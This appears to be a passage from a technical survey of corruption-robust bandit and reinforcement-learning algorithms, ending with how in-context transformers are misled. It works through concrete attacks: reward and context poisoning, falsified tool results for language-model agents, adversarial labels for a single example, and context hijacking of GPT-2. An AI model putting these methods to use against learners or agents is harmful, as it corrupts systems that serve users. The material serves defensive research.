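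The learner can do more against an adversary with a limited budget. Secure-BARBAR uses its clean rewards to keep BARBAR's estimates within a plausible range. In the corruption model, corruption then adds at most the smaller of $C$ and $T/\sqrt{B}$ to the regret, ignoring factors of $K$ and logarithms. Rangi and colleagues outline a similar result for the attack model, but only when $C$ is known. They leave open what a few checks can achieve against an adversary that sees the action and has an unknown budget.

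Shi's result doesn't cover this case because it assumes enough checks, but it does confirm that a learner with enough checks can handle this attack model. In Shi's setting, a team of agents shares a budget of checks, and the adversary sees both the arm and whether the agent is checking it. About $K(\log T)/\Delta^2$ checks, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap and the logarithm also grows with the size of the team, make the regret independent of the corruption, even if the adversary can falsify a fixed share of all rewards. The agents send each other recommendations with confidence intervals computed only from checked rewards, and they ignore a recommendation whose interval lies below another's. If N agents instead copy raw rewards into one another's histories, a single false reward enters N histories, and the regret due to corruption can grow N-fold.

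Several untrusted sources are a poor substitute for a trusted one. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) considers evaluators who are honest on some kinds of question and biased on others. Suppose four out of ten evaluators are honest about which of two arms is better. If one of the six liars votes with them, the votes split five to five whichever arm is better. No method of combining the votes can then identify the better arm, so regret is linear. (In the paper's proof, the liars' ratings don't depend on which arm is better, which would make the two cases look different, but an even split fixes this.) Random audits restore regret of order $\sqrt T$, apart from a linear term for the bias the learner tolerates. In the paper's tests, the learner recovered the true ranking with audits when 80% of evaluators were adversarial, while taking the median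 vote did worse than the simplest baseline.

### Tool results, clicks and logs

The attack model applies to falsified tool results. When a language-model agent calls a search engine or a database, whoever controls the connection sees the request and the true answer, and then decides what to return. Only the answers they change count toward their budget. Under Liu and colleagues' accounting, someone who plants false answers in advance is in the same position if only the answers the agent reads count toward the budget. A learner that compares ten tools by their results therefore faces a loss of order KC, or more if it doesn't know C. The model overstates the possible damage when the adversary controls only one of the ten tools. The agent can check an answer if it can repeat the request over a separate, trusted connection.

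A bot that fakes clicks also sees the recommendation before it responds, but it has to open the page first, so it can't appear only in the rounds when the learner plays the best arm. If every bot visit counts as one unit of corruption, even when the bot does nothing, the corruption model applies and the added loss can be of order C. ε-contamination, the best fit for fake streams, counts visits in the same way. Clicks are harder to check than tool results because a fake user has no true reward to look up. The system would need feedback from users it knows to be real.

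An edited log fits neither model, because the editor works afterwards and knows which arms ended up with few records. Changing one reward moves an average over 5 records by up to 0.2, but an average over 1,000 by at most 0.001. The margin of $C/n$ still covers such edits, as it doesn't depend on when they happen. However, a learner that has only the log can't gather fresh rewards to outweigh the corrupted ones, so it may be unable to choose between arms when the margins are wide.

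A corruption budget for a log must also distinguish added records from altered ones. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, study public rankings of AI models based on users' votes between pairs of models. With each claim that one model beats another, they publish the number of corrupted votes the claim can withstand. A forged vote adds a win, while a flipped vote also removes a loss, so it shifts the balance twice as far. Their certificate for forged votes alone fails against an attacker who flips votes after seeing them. Another version counts each corrupted record roughly twice as heavily and stays valid even against an attacker who knows the entire sequence, including future votes. In a set of 1.8 million real votes from Chatbot Arena, claims about clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes.

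## Corrupted rewards and observations in problems with features and states

In a plain bandit, a false reward distorts the learner's estimate for only one arm. A recommender with thousands of items can't learn about each one separately, so it generalizes across items with similar features. A false reward for one item then also changes the recommender's estimates for items whose rewards the adversary didn't corrupt. Agents that move between states have the same problem, because a false reward in one state changes the estimated value of every state that leads to it.

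### Why one false reward affects many actions

The usual model of such a learner is the linear contextual bandit. In each round, the learner sees a list of available actions, which may differ from round to round. A vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, called features, describes each action together with the current situation, such as the user's taste. The reward is

$$r = \langle x,\theta\rangle + \text{noise},$$

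where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The learner doesn't know the $d$ coefficients in $\theta$, which are the same for all actions. Regret compares each choice with the best action on that round's list.

LinUCB, the linear version of UCB, estimates $\theta$ by ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ that keeps the coefficients small. It also keeps a matrix $\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, which summarizes the features of the actions played so far. It then plays the action with the highest

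$$\langle x,\hat\theta\rangle + \beta\,\|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad \|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x}.$$

The second term is a margin for uncertainty. It is large when the learner has rarely played actions with similar features.

If an adversary adds $c$ to the reward of round $i$, the estimate $\hat\theta$ shifts by $c\,\Sigma^{-1}x_i$. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda = 1$, and the learner has played the action $(1,0)$ 99 times and the action $(0,1)$ once. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are then 100 and 2. Adding 1 to one of the 99 rewards raises the first coefficient by 1/100. Adding 1 to the single reward of $(0,1)$ raises the second coefficient by 1/2, fifty times as much. This second change also raises the predicted reward of $(0.6, 0.8)$, an action the learner has never played, by 0.4. An adversary that sees the action before changing the reward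 can save its budget for directions the learner has rarely played.

The simplest defense is to widen the margin in proportion to the budget C, as with arm elimination. Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2022), in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that LinUCB with such a margin has regret of order $d(C+1)\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. C multiplies $\sqrt T$ because the margin has to allow for an adversary that spends its whole budget where it would do the most harm.

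### Giving uncertain observations less weight

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, limit the harm at its source. Their learner gives each observation a weight in the regression,

$$w_i = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\alpha}{\|x_i\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}}\right\},$$

where $\Sigma_i$ is the matrix just before round $i$, now built from weighted observations. An observation counts fully if the learner was already fairly sure about that direction. Otherwise it counts less, in proportion to the uncertainty.

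In the example, let $\alpha = 0.1$ and suppose the first diagonal entry has again reached 100. The uncertainty of $(1,0)$ is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so a new observation of it has full weight. The first observation of $(0,1)$ has an uncertainty of 1 and therefore a weight of 0.1. A false reward of 1 now raises the second coefficient by $0.1/1.1 = 0.09$ instead of 0.5. True rewards also count less, so the learner needs about 180 observations of $(0,1)$ to reduce its uncertainty to 0.1, compared with 99 without the weights.

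With these weights, the combined effect of all false rewards on the estimate is at most

$$\sum_i |c_i|\,w_i\,\|x_i\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} \le \alpha C.$$

Ordinary noise of size $\sigma$ has an effect of about $\sigma\sqrt d$. He et al. set $\alpha$ to about $\sigma\sqrt d/C$, so the false rewards do no more damage than the noise. The margin then only has to be about twice its usual size, however large $C$ is.

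The regret is at most about $\beta$ times the sum of the uncertainties of the actions played, where $\beta$ is now of order $\sigma\sqrt d$. In rounds with full weight, the uncertainties add up to at most order $\sqrt{dT}$, as in ordinary LinUCB. In the other rounds they add up to order $d/\alpha$, or $\sqrt d\,C/\sigma$. Multiplying both by $\beta$ and treating $\sigma$ as a constant gives

$$\tilde O(d\sqrt T + dC).$$

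Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) proved in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that a term of order $dC$ is unavoidable when the adversary sees the action before choosing the corruption. A plain bandit is the special case in which each of the $K$ arms has its own feature, so $d = K$ and the term becomes $KC$.

If C is unknown, He and colleagues set their algorithm's corruption budget to $\sqrt T$. Regret then stays at order $d\sqrt T$ if C is at most $\sqrt T$, but there is no guarantee if C is larger. This limit comes from the same trade-off as in plain bandits. With $d$ features, an algorithm with regret of at most $R_T$ on clean data can suffer linear regret once the corruption reaches order $R_T/d$. He and colleagues point out that the limit disappears in the corruption model, where their algorithm can be combined with a method from Wei, Dann and Zimmert's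 *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) to reach $\tilde O(d\sqrt T + dC)$ without knowing C.

The weighted regression can also be used without UCB exploration. Xu and colleagues use it in Thompson sampling, where it sets the center of the distribution from which the algorithm draws its coefficients.

### Other robust algorithms

Bogunovic and colleagues' robust phased elimination avoids rarely seen directions, but it requires a fixed, finite set of actions. In each phase, the learner picks a small group of actions whose features cover all the directions that still matter, and plays each at least a minimum number of times. It averages the rewards of each action, estimates $\theta$ from that phase alone, and drops the actions that look clearly worse, using margins widened to account for C. Because every action in the regression has many rewards, no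 single reward has much influence.

The method doesn't work for a news site or a shop, where the available actions change with each visitor. The learner can't play an action a fixed number of times if its exact combination of features may never come up again. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) makes this point about elimination methods in general.

Ding and colleagues' algorithm for an unknown budget, RobustBandit, handles changing actions. It divides the run into stretches of equal length and restarts LinUCB at the start of each. Exp3 picks the budget LinUCB is set to withstand (0, 1, 2, 4 and so on) and uses each stretch's total reward to learn which choice works best.

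The table compares the bounds for ten features, a million rounds and 100 units of corruption, leaving out constants and logarithms. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound above one million guarantees nothing.

| Algorithm | Actions may change | Bound if C is known | Bound if C is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB with a wider margin | yes | 1,010,000 | none |
| RobustBandit | yes | not needed | about 10 million |
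| Uncertainty weighting | yes | 11,000 | 20,000 |
| Robust phased elimination | no | 6,300 | none of use |

Bogunovic and colleagues prove that not knowing C adds only a term of order $C^2$, here 10,000. This result does not apply to the last entry because it requires C to be at most $\sqrt T/(4d(\log\log d+18)\log T)$, which is about 0.1 in this example. Their extension to larger budgets multiplies $C^2$ by $d^2(\log T)^2$, which makes the bound larger than the number of rounds.

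RobustBandit's bound is also useless at this size, so the evidence for the algorithm is experimental. Ding and colleagues tested it with these same numbers, and 20 actions per round, on simulated data and on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix. RobustBandit had lower regret than LinUCB, Thompson sampling and a greedy learner under two kinds of reward attack. A variant that never restarts has no guarantee but did even better.

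Bogunovic and colleagues prove that if the contexts are diverse enough, a greedy learner, which never explores on purpose, is robust without special protection and without knowing C, because the variety of users provides enough exploration. Ding and colleagues object that this diversity condition rarely holds, because a learner that favors certain actions sees a biased selection of features.

Work from 2026 mostly extends these ideas to less tidy problems. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, allow noise with occasional extreme values, as in financial data, where even the variance may be infinite. They combine a weight similar to that of He and colleagues with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly for large ones, so an extreme reward can pull the estimate only so far.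 If the noise has a finite $p$-th moment, with $p$ between 1 and 2, the regret is of order

$$d\,T^{1/p} + d\,T^{(2-p)/(2p)}\max(1,C).$$

With finite variance ($p=2$), this is the bound of He and colleagues. With $p = 1.5$ and a million rounds, each unit of corruption adds ten times as much to the bound as it does with finite variance. Each update takes the same amount of computation however long the history is.

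In *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026), actions also use up limited resources, and the adversary falsifies both the reward and the reported resource use. In a simulation of 20,000 rounds, the adversary altered 1,000 rounds, always when one particular action was the best. Regret, as a percentage of the best achievable result, rose from 0.76% to 2.01% for an ordinary learner and to 1.33% for one that protected both the reward and resource data. Protecting only the rewards gave 1.38%, so most of the benefit came from protecting the rewards. The robust learners were given a bound on the corruption in advance.

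*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) makes the same assumption. Its learner may favor one arm over another only if the rewards justify it, and the learner widens its decision thresholds so that false rewards don't create unjustified preferences. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) goes beyond linear rewards to any class of functions that standard regression software can fit, and it also handles corrupted rewards.

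### Problems in which no cheap attack exists

In a plain bandit, an attacker can promote any arm by lowering the rewards of the others. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, prove that this isn't always possible when a fixed set of actions shares the same coefficients. They call a problem attackable if an attacker can make any learner with sublinear regret play a target action almost always, while changing the rewards by a total amount that grows more slowly than $T$.

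A learner that plays the target almost always sees a great many of its rewards. The attacker can't afford to falsify them all, so the learner ends up with an accurate estimate of the target's reward. The attacker therefore needs false coefficients $\tilde\theta$ that give the target $\tilde x$ its true reward and every other action less:

$$\langle\tilde x,\tilde\theta\rangle = \langle\tilde x,\theta\rangle, \qquad \langle x_a,\tilde\theta\rangle < \langle\tilde x,\theta\rangle \ \text{ for all other actions } x_a.$$

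The length of $\tilde\theta$ must also be at most 1, which keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the true ones. The problem is attackable exactly when such a $\tilde\theta$ exists.

Suppose the target action has features $(0,1)$, the only other action has features $(1,2)$, and the true coefficients are $(1,1)$. (Dividing all the vectors by ten would satisfy the length limit without changing the answer.) The true rewards are then 1 and 3. The attacker can pretend that the coefficients are $(-2,1)$, which leaves the target's reward at 1 but makes the better action's reward appear to be $-2+2=0$. To do this, the attacker subtracts 3 from the reward whenever the learner plays the better action, which soon becomes rare.

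Now suppose we add a third action, $(-1,2)$, with a true reward of 1. To keep the target's reward at 1, the attacker must leave the second coefficient at 1 and can change only the first, to some value $s$. The other two actions then appear to have rewards of $2+s$ and $2-s$, which average 2, so at least one always looks better than the target. Lowering both rewards would require lowering the second coefficient, which also lowers the target's reward. The features of the two actions add up to four times those of the target, so their average reward is twice the target's, and at least one action looks better than the target as long as the target's reward is positive. In such a problem, even ordinary LinUCB resists every attack that promotes this target using little corruption.

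The learner can still suffer high regret, because an attacker may choose a different target. With false coefficients of $(-1,0)$, the action $(-1,2)$ keeps its true reward of 1, while the rewards of $(1,2)$ and $(0,1)$ appear to be $-1$ and 0. A small amount of corruption can therefore make the learner play $(-1,2)$ almost always and lose 2 per round. The third action protects users from seeing one particular inferior item too often, but not from bad recommendations in general.

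Features do not protect users in this way if each arm has its own coefficients, as in the problem studied in *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020). A false reward then affects the estimates for all users, but only for one arm. If the target arm's true rewards are positive, the attacker can replace the rewards of all other arms with noise around zero, and any learner with sublinear regret will come to prefer the target for every user.

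Where an attack is possible, the attacker doesn't need to know the true coefficients. In Wang, Xu and Wang's method, the attacker first falsifies rewards to make the target look best, so that it can observe the target's true rewards. It then checks whether the problem is attackable and, if so, begins the real attack. The total change to the rewards is of order $T^{3/4}$ against LinUCB and $T^{4/5}$ against robust phased elimination. Both exceed the roughly $\sqrt T$ that phased elimination can tolerate, so the attack doesn't contradict its guarantee. The switch between stages changes the distribution of rewards, which a learner could detect.

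### True rewards credited to the wrong situation

In context poisoning, the attacker leaves the reward alone and falsifies the features that the learner records with it.

Garcelon and colleagues' attack on LinUCB inflates the features. Suppose users have a single feature with value 1, arm A yields a reward of 0.8 per unit of the feature, and arm B, the target, yields 0.5. Whenever LinUCB is about to play A, the attacker reports a feature value of 4. This multiplies all arms' scores by the same factor, so LinUCB still plays A. It receives the true reward of 0.8 and records it with the feature value 4. It then estimates that A yields only 0.2 per unit, so B looks better for every user whose features it sees correctly.

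The attacker has to know the learner's internal estimates and a minimum for the target's reward. If the true features are small enough that the inflated values stay within the allowed range, the number of times LinUCB plays other arms grows only as a power of $\log T$. In simulations of a million rounds with 30% of the arms as targets, the attack raised the targets' share of LinUCB's choices from 29% to 99% on synthetic data, with similar results on ratings of jokes and films. With Thompson sampling, the targets' share rose only from 27% to 31% on the synthetic data, probably because the attacker couldn't predict the algorithm's random choices. However, it rose to 97% and 99% on the two sets of ratings.

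Malware on one user's device could falsify that user's features by altering cookies. In a second experiment, the attacker controlled one of 100 users and wanted the learner to show that user the arm they liked least. LinUCB showed that arm in 88% of the user's visits on synthetic data and over 99% on both sets of ratings, compared with less than 1% without the attack. The attacker must falsify the features at every visit, so the total change grows in proportion to $T$. The attack is impossible if, for every possible set of features, some other arm has a higher upper confidence bound than the target.

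Defenses against false rewards largely carry over to false features, because a true reward with false features has the same effect on the regression as a false reward with those features. In the example, an action with feature value 4 should have a reward of $4\times 0.8 = 3.2$, so recording 0.8 is like subtracting 2.4 from the reward. If the coefficient vector has length at most 1, the equivalent change in reward is never larger than the change in the features. Ding and colleagues use this fact to prove that LinUCB with a wider margin and RobustBandit each have the same order of regret under either attack. They measure the size of a feature attack by summing the changes to all arms' features.

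The same argument extends the uncertainty weights to false features, although He and colleagues state their theorem only for rewards. In the regression, false features act like bounded false rewards. They can also distort the current choice, which adds at most about 2C to the regret. The regret therefore remains of order $d\sqrt T + dC$. This bound does not help the user with the infected device, because the attacker's changes keep growing with the number of visits.

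Simple checks catch some of these attacks. Garcelon and colleagues note that inflated features are easy to detect once they exceed the expected range. To detect reward attacks, they suggest comparing each arm's new average with older data. They also think altered cookies are harder to notice than altered clicks, and that purchases are hard to fake even for someone who controls the device.

### Poisoning in Markov decision processes

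In a Markov decision process, the standard model of a task with states, an agent values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the states it leads to, usually discounted for delay. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a false reward of 1 five steps ahead adds $0.9^5 = 0.59$ to the value of the first step towards it.

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) limits how much the attacker may change each reward, but not how many rewards it may change. The paper gives a threshold for this limit below which no attack can force the agent into the attacker's chosen policy, and a higher threshold above which an attack always succeeds. As in the linear bandit, some problems are therefore safe from a given attacker.

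Above the upper threshold, how long an attack takes depends on whether the attacker adapts to what the agent has learned so far. Zhang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, an adaptive attacker needs polynomially many steps in the number of states, while a non-adaptive one may need exponentially many.

For example, in a chain of 20 states where one of two actions leads forward and the other sends the agent back to the start, an agent that acts at random passes all 20 about once in a million attempts. An attacker that waits for it to reach the end must therefore wait a very long time. An adaptive attacker can instead reward each step forward until the agent has learned it, and then change the rewards again once the agent reaches the end.

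The chain also makes defense harder. A robust bandit algorithm can replay any arm whose estimate is uncertain, but an agent has to reach a state before it can test an action there, and false data may have led it to avoid the route. To address this, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Exploration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, combined the optimism of UCB with action elimination. They gave the first sublinear regret guarantees under corruption of both rewards and transitions that don't require the agent to know the amount of corruption. Wei, Dann and Zimmert improved the dependence on corruption. For problems with a finite number of states and actions, their regret is of order $\sqrt T + C$, where $T$ now counts episodes and the bound omits factors that depend on the size of the problem.

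These guarantees are of little use if an adversary corrupts a fixed share of the episodes. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers an adversary that can rewrite the rewards and transitions in a share ε of all episodes, and proves that no algorithm can then guarantee a policy closer to the best one than order ε. Unmodified natural policy gradient, a standard method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, gets within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the false rewards are bounded. A version that filters out suspicious data tolerates false rewards of any size and gets within order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. If the adversary corrupts 1% of the episodes, these three bounds are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, ignoring constants.

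## Why a transformer that learns in context can be misled by its context

If a transformer's weights make it run a standard learning algorithm on its interaction history, false rewards will affect it as they affect that algorithm. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) proves that such weights exist for LinUCB, for Thompson sampling in linear bandits, and for UCB-VI, which extends the optimism of UCB to tasks with states.

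To imitate LinUCB, the network must solve a ridge regression on the history. Its layers do this by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the coefficients in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For $T$ rounds, roughly $\sqrt T$ layers can bring the network's action probabilities arbitrarily close to those of a slightly randomized LinUCB. Thompson sampling also requires a matrix square root to give its random draws the right spread, which further layers can approximate. For episodes of $H$ steps, $2H+8$ layers exactly reproduce a randomized version of UCB-VI.

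A network built to imitate LinUCB would share LinUCB's weaknesses. A false reward that changes LinUCB's choices by shifting its coefficients would change the network's choices in nearly the same way.

### What a transformer can compute and what training produces

The same kind of proof works for many other learners. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) shows that a transformer can approximate any learner that keeps a bounded summary of its history and updates it smoothly. These learners seem to include some robust algorithms for linear bandits, such as regression that gives less weight to uncertain observations. The architecture is therefore probably not what makes a transformer vulnerable. The algorithm a network learns depends on its training, and Wu and colleagues found that networks trained with different rewards made different decisions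 on the same kind of task.

Lin and colleagues also prove that training on recorded histories leads to a network that imitates the intended algorithm, but only with enough data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound for LinUCB with $A$ actions and $d$ features adds a regret of

$$T^2\sqrt{\frac{T^{3.5}d^2A^3}{n}}$$

for a network trained on $n$ histories. With 100 rounds, five features and ten actions, this falls below 100, the most that a learner could lose if the reward gap is at most 1, only when $n$ exceeds about $2.5\times 10^{15}$. Real training sets are far smaller, so the proof does not tell us what a real network has learned.

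The result of Lee and colleagues that DPT acts as a posterior sampler also depends on an idealized training run. DPT's training loss is lowest when the probability it gives to each arm is

$$P(a^\star = a \mid D),$$

the share of training tasks with history $D$ in which arm $a$ was the best action $a^\star$. Thompson sampling plays each arm with this same probability if its prior is the mix of tasks in training. The theorem assumes that the network matches these probabilities exactly for every history.

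It also assumes that whoever chose the actions in the training histories knew no more about the task than the history showed. Lee and colleagues trained a second DPT on logs that violated this assumption by including extra plays of the best arm. This model behaved like an algorithm that picks the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, which favors arms with many recorded plays. An adversary might be able to promote an arm to such a model by adding plays of it with ordinary rewards.

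Trained DPTs are not exact posterior samplers. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested this in bandits with normally distributed rewards, rewards of 0 and 1, and linear rewards. In the first two cases, a posterior sampler needs only the number of plays and the total reward of each arm, so the order of the records should make no difference. Chen and colleagues sorted the records from lowest to highest reward and, in a separate test, replaced the rewards with others that preserved the relevant totals. DPT's action probabilities shifted systematically in every test. The shifts are real but not necessarily large, because each test covered 5,000 tasks, enough for even a small shift to produce a tiny p-value.

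Chen and colleagues also built two variants of DPT that predict rewards and can therefore generate imaginary continuations of a history. A posterior sampler's later action probabilities, averaged over these continuations, should equal its current ones. One variant failed this test in every setting and the other in all but two. Yet the second variant's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling in bandits with normally distributed rewards. Low regret on clean tasks is therefore weak evidence about how a network will respond to a poisoned history.

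An adversary with access to a stored log could influence DPT just by reordering the entries, which would have no effect on a true posterior sampler. Chen and colleagues did not search for the most harmful order, so it is unclear how much an adversary could gain. Removing position information made the order irrelevant, but replacing the rewards still changed the network's choices.

### When the model of the data leaves out the adversary

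Suppose a network does carry out posterior sampling exactly. Its model of the data comes from clean training tasks, so it treats every reward as genuine. If an arm's mean has a normal prior with mean $m_0$ and variance $s_0^2$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then after $n$ rewards with average $\bar r$ the posterior has

$$\text{mean } \frac{m_0/s_0^2 + n\bar r/\sigma^2}{1/s_0^2+n/\sigma^2} \quad\text{and variance } \frac{1}{1/s_0^2+n/\sigma^2}.$$

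If an adversary adds $b$ to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rewards, then as the number of rewards $n$ grows, their average approaches $\mu+\varepsilon b$ instead of the true mean $\mu$. The prior's influence fades, so the posterior mean approaches the same wrong value. The posterior variance shrinks towards zero, so the learner becomes more certain of this wrong estimate.

For example, let two arms have means of 0.6 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, as in DPT's training tasks. The adversary subtracts 1.5 from 10% of the better arm's rewards, which lowers its apparent mean from 0.6 to 0.45. The table gives the probability that posterior sampling picks the better arm given a finished log, ignoring the prior and assuming that each arm's average reward equals its expected value.

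| Rewards per arm in the log | Clean log | Poisoned log |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 35% |
| 50 | 95% | 20% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

Bayesian learning can handle such an attack if the learner's model includes it. Suppose the model assumes that each reward has a 10% chance of being false, and that false rewards are equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and 3. A reward of −0.9 from an arm with a mean near 0.6 would then have a 99.98% probability of being false, and the learner would nearly ignore it. *Bayesian Robustness* (2019) compared a standard method of posterior sampling with an outlier-resistant version on ε-contaminated data. The resistant version recovered the true parameters with less error, though the error grew with the share of outliers and the number of dimensions.

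Some error remains even then. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) points out that the simplest case of regression under ε-contamination is estimating the mean of a normal distribution from contaminated samples. If the learner in the example used the median, its estimate for the better arm would settle near 0.56, which is above 0.5 but would stay below 0.6 no matter how long the log was. If rewards are clicks, a false 0 looks exactly like a real 0, so a better model of the noise can't identify it.

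A trained DPT might do better or worse than the figures in the table. A reward of −0.9 is five standard deviations below the better arm's mean, and such an arm produces a reward that low only about once in 3.5 million plays. Training therefore includes almost no logs in which a tenth of the rewards are this low. Lee and colleagues found that DPT coped with noisier rewards than it had seen in training, and with rewards of 0 and 1. But random noise averages out over many plays, and an adversary's changes don't, because they all push in the same direction. Sasnauskas and colleagues measured how reward poisoning affects an undefended DPT, which is the starting point for their adversarial training.

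### How one altered example can produce any prediction

Most research on misleading contexts uses labeled examples instead of rewards. The model sees pairs of inputs and correct answers, called labels, and has to give the answer for a new input, the query. The experiments in the rest of this section all use such examples, not histories of actions and rewards. Unlike a bandit learner's choices, which determine which rewards it sees next, the model's predictions don't change the examples it is given.

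*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single altered example can make a simple transformer give any answer. Each example has features $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, and the labels follow a linear rule that changes from task to task. The transformer has one layer of linear attention, which skips the step that normally turns attention scores into weights adding up to 1.

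The layer first scores how well each example matches the query $x_q$, using a trained matrix $A$ to compute $x_i^\top A x_q$. It then multiplies each label by its score, adds up the results over all $M$ examples, multiplies the sum by a trained number $v$ and divides by $M$. With $W = vA$, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,x_i^\top W x_q.$$

A layer of this type could also compute other terms, but under the training procedure in the proof their weights stay at zero.

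This formula is one step of gradient descent. Start with all coefficients $u$ at zero and measure the error by

$$L(u)=\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(u^\top x_i-y_i)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla L(0)=-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i x_i.$$

A step against this gradient, with the matrix $W^\top$ in place of a step size, gives $u=\frac1M W^\top\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction $u^\top x_q$ then equals the formula above.

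Each label enters the formula once, multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on the labels. An attacker who controls the first example can therefore choose a target $y_{\text{bad}}$ and solve for the label that produces it:

$$y_{\text{adv}}=\frac{M\,y_{\text{bad}}-\sum_{i=2}^{M}y_i\,x_i^\top Wx_q}{x_1^\top W x_q}.$$

This works unless the denominator is zero, which has probability zero when the features are drawn at random from a normal distribution.

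Suppose the rule is $y=2x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now the two features of one example. Let $W$ be the identity matrix. The query is $(1,2)$, so the correct answer is 4. The context has four examples.

| Features | Label | Match with the query | Label × match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | −3 | 9 |

The last column adds up to 16, and dividing by 4 gives the correct prediction, 4. To change the prediction to −5, the attacker needs a total of −20. The last three examples contribute 7, so the attacker changes the first example's label from 3 to −9 to make it contribute −27. A label of 131 would make the prediction 100.

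The attacker can also leave the label at 3 and change the features. Their match with the query must then be −9, and the smallest features that achieve this are $(-1.8,-3.6)$. Neither the label nor the feature vector necessarily looks extreme on its own.

Adding examples weakens an attack on a single label. With 100 copies of each example, the attacker would have to change that label by 1,200 instead of 12. But an attacker who can alter 100 of the 400 labels again needs to change each by 12. When the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the labels, the size of the context cancels out, as it did in the shift $\varepsilon b$ of an arm's average.

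The attacker in the proof knows the query in advance. This is a restriction because the same altered label affects other queries differently. It would matter less in a plain bandit, because the agent faces the same problem of finding the best arm in every round.

### Attacks on larger networks

Anwar and colleagues next trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, on regression tasks with 20 features and 40 examples. They had no formula for attacking these networks, so they adjusted the altered entries step by step to bring the prediction closer to a target.

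In a network with eight layers, altering the features of one example brought the prediction very close to the target. Attacks on labels usually had to alter several examples. A reward plays the role of a label, so false rewards may be less effective than false observations. However, single-label attacks were also less successful against ordinary least squares, even though its predictions are linear in the labels, so changing one label can in principle produce almost any answer. An attacker with a better search method might therefore need to alter fewer labels than were needed in the experiment.

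Longer contexts helped when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but not when it could alter a fixed proportion, as in the calculation above. Adding layers did not consistently help. Adversarial training helped even against attacks that altered more examples than the training attacks did.

An attacker without access to the network could try to develop an attack on a copy. Anwar and colleagues tested this by training networks with the same design from different random starting points. Attacks transferred well between networks with three or six layers but became less reliable as the networks grew. The formula for the one-layer network caused large errors in the GPT-2-style networks but did not make them give the target answer. A copy may therefore be good enough for an attacker who only wants wrong answers, but not for one who wants a particular answer.

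The poor transfer and Chen and colleagues' tests of DPT both suggest that networks with similar accuracy on clean data can use different learning algorithms. A defender cannot assume that an attack on least squares or one-step gradient descent will reveal a trained network's weak points.

### Depth and longer contexts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, found that deeper networks are harder to mislead. Their attacker uses only true statements. Three versions of GPT-2 correctly named tennis as Rafael Nadal's best sport. Li and colleagues then repeated a sentence saying that Nadal is not good at basketball before asking the question. The 12-layer version answered "basketball" after 2 repetitions, while the 24-layer and 36-layer versions needed 8 and 11. The deeper versions also have wider layers, so this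 comparison alone doesn't show that depth caused the difference.

Li and colleagues' theory isolates depth. It models classification by a linear transformer in which each of $L$ layers carries out one gradient step. The misleading examples lie right at the boundary between two classes, close to the query but with the opposite label. For $N$ such examples, $d$ features and $n$ examples per training task, the error rate is at most

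$$c_1-c_2\left(1-\frac{\kappa}{L}\right)^L, \qquad\text{where } \kappa \text{ is of order } \frac{Nd}{n},$$

up to logarithmic factors, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. A deeper network takes smaller steps, so the misleading examples pull it less far from what it learned in training.

The benefit of depth levels off quickly in this bound. If $\kappa=0.5$, the term $(1-\kappa/L)^L$ is 0.50 with one layer and 0.60 with eight, and it stays below 0.61 at any depth. Doubling the number of examples per training task halves $\kappa$, which raises the term to 0.75 with one layer. In Li and colleagues' experiments with linear transformers, accuracy fell towards 50% as they added misleading examples, but it fell more slowly in deeper networks and in those trained on longer contexts.

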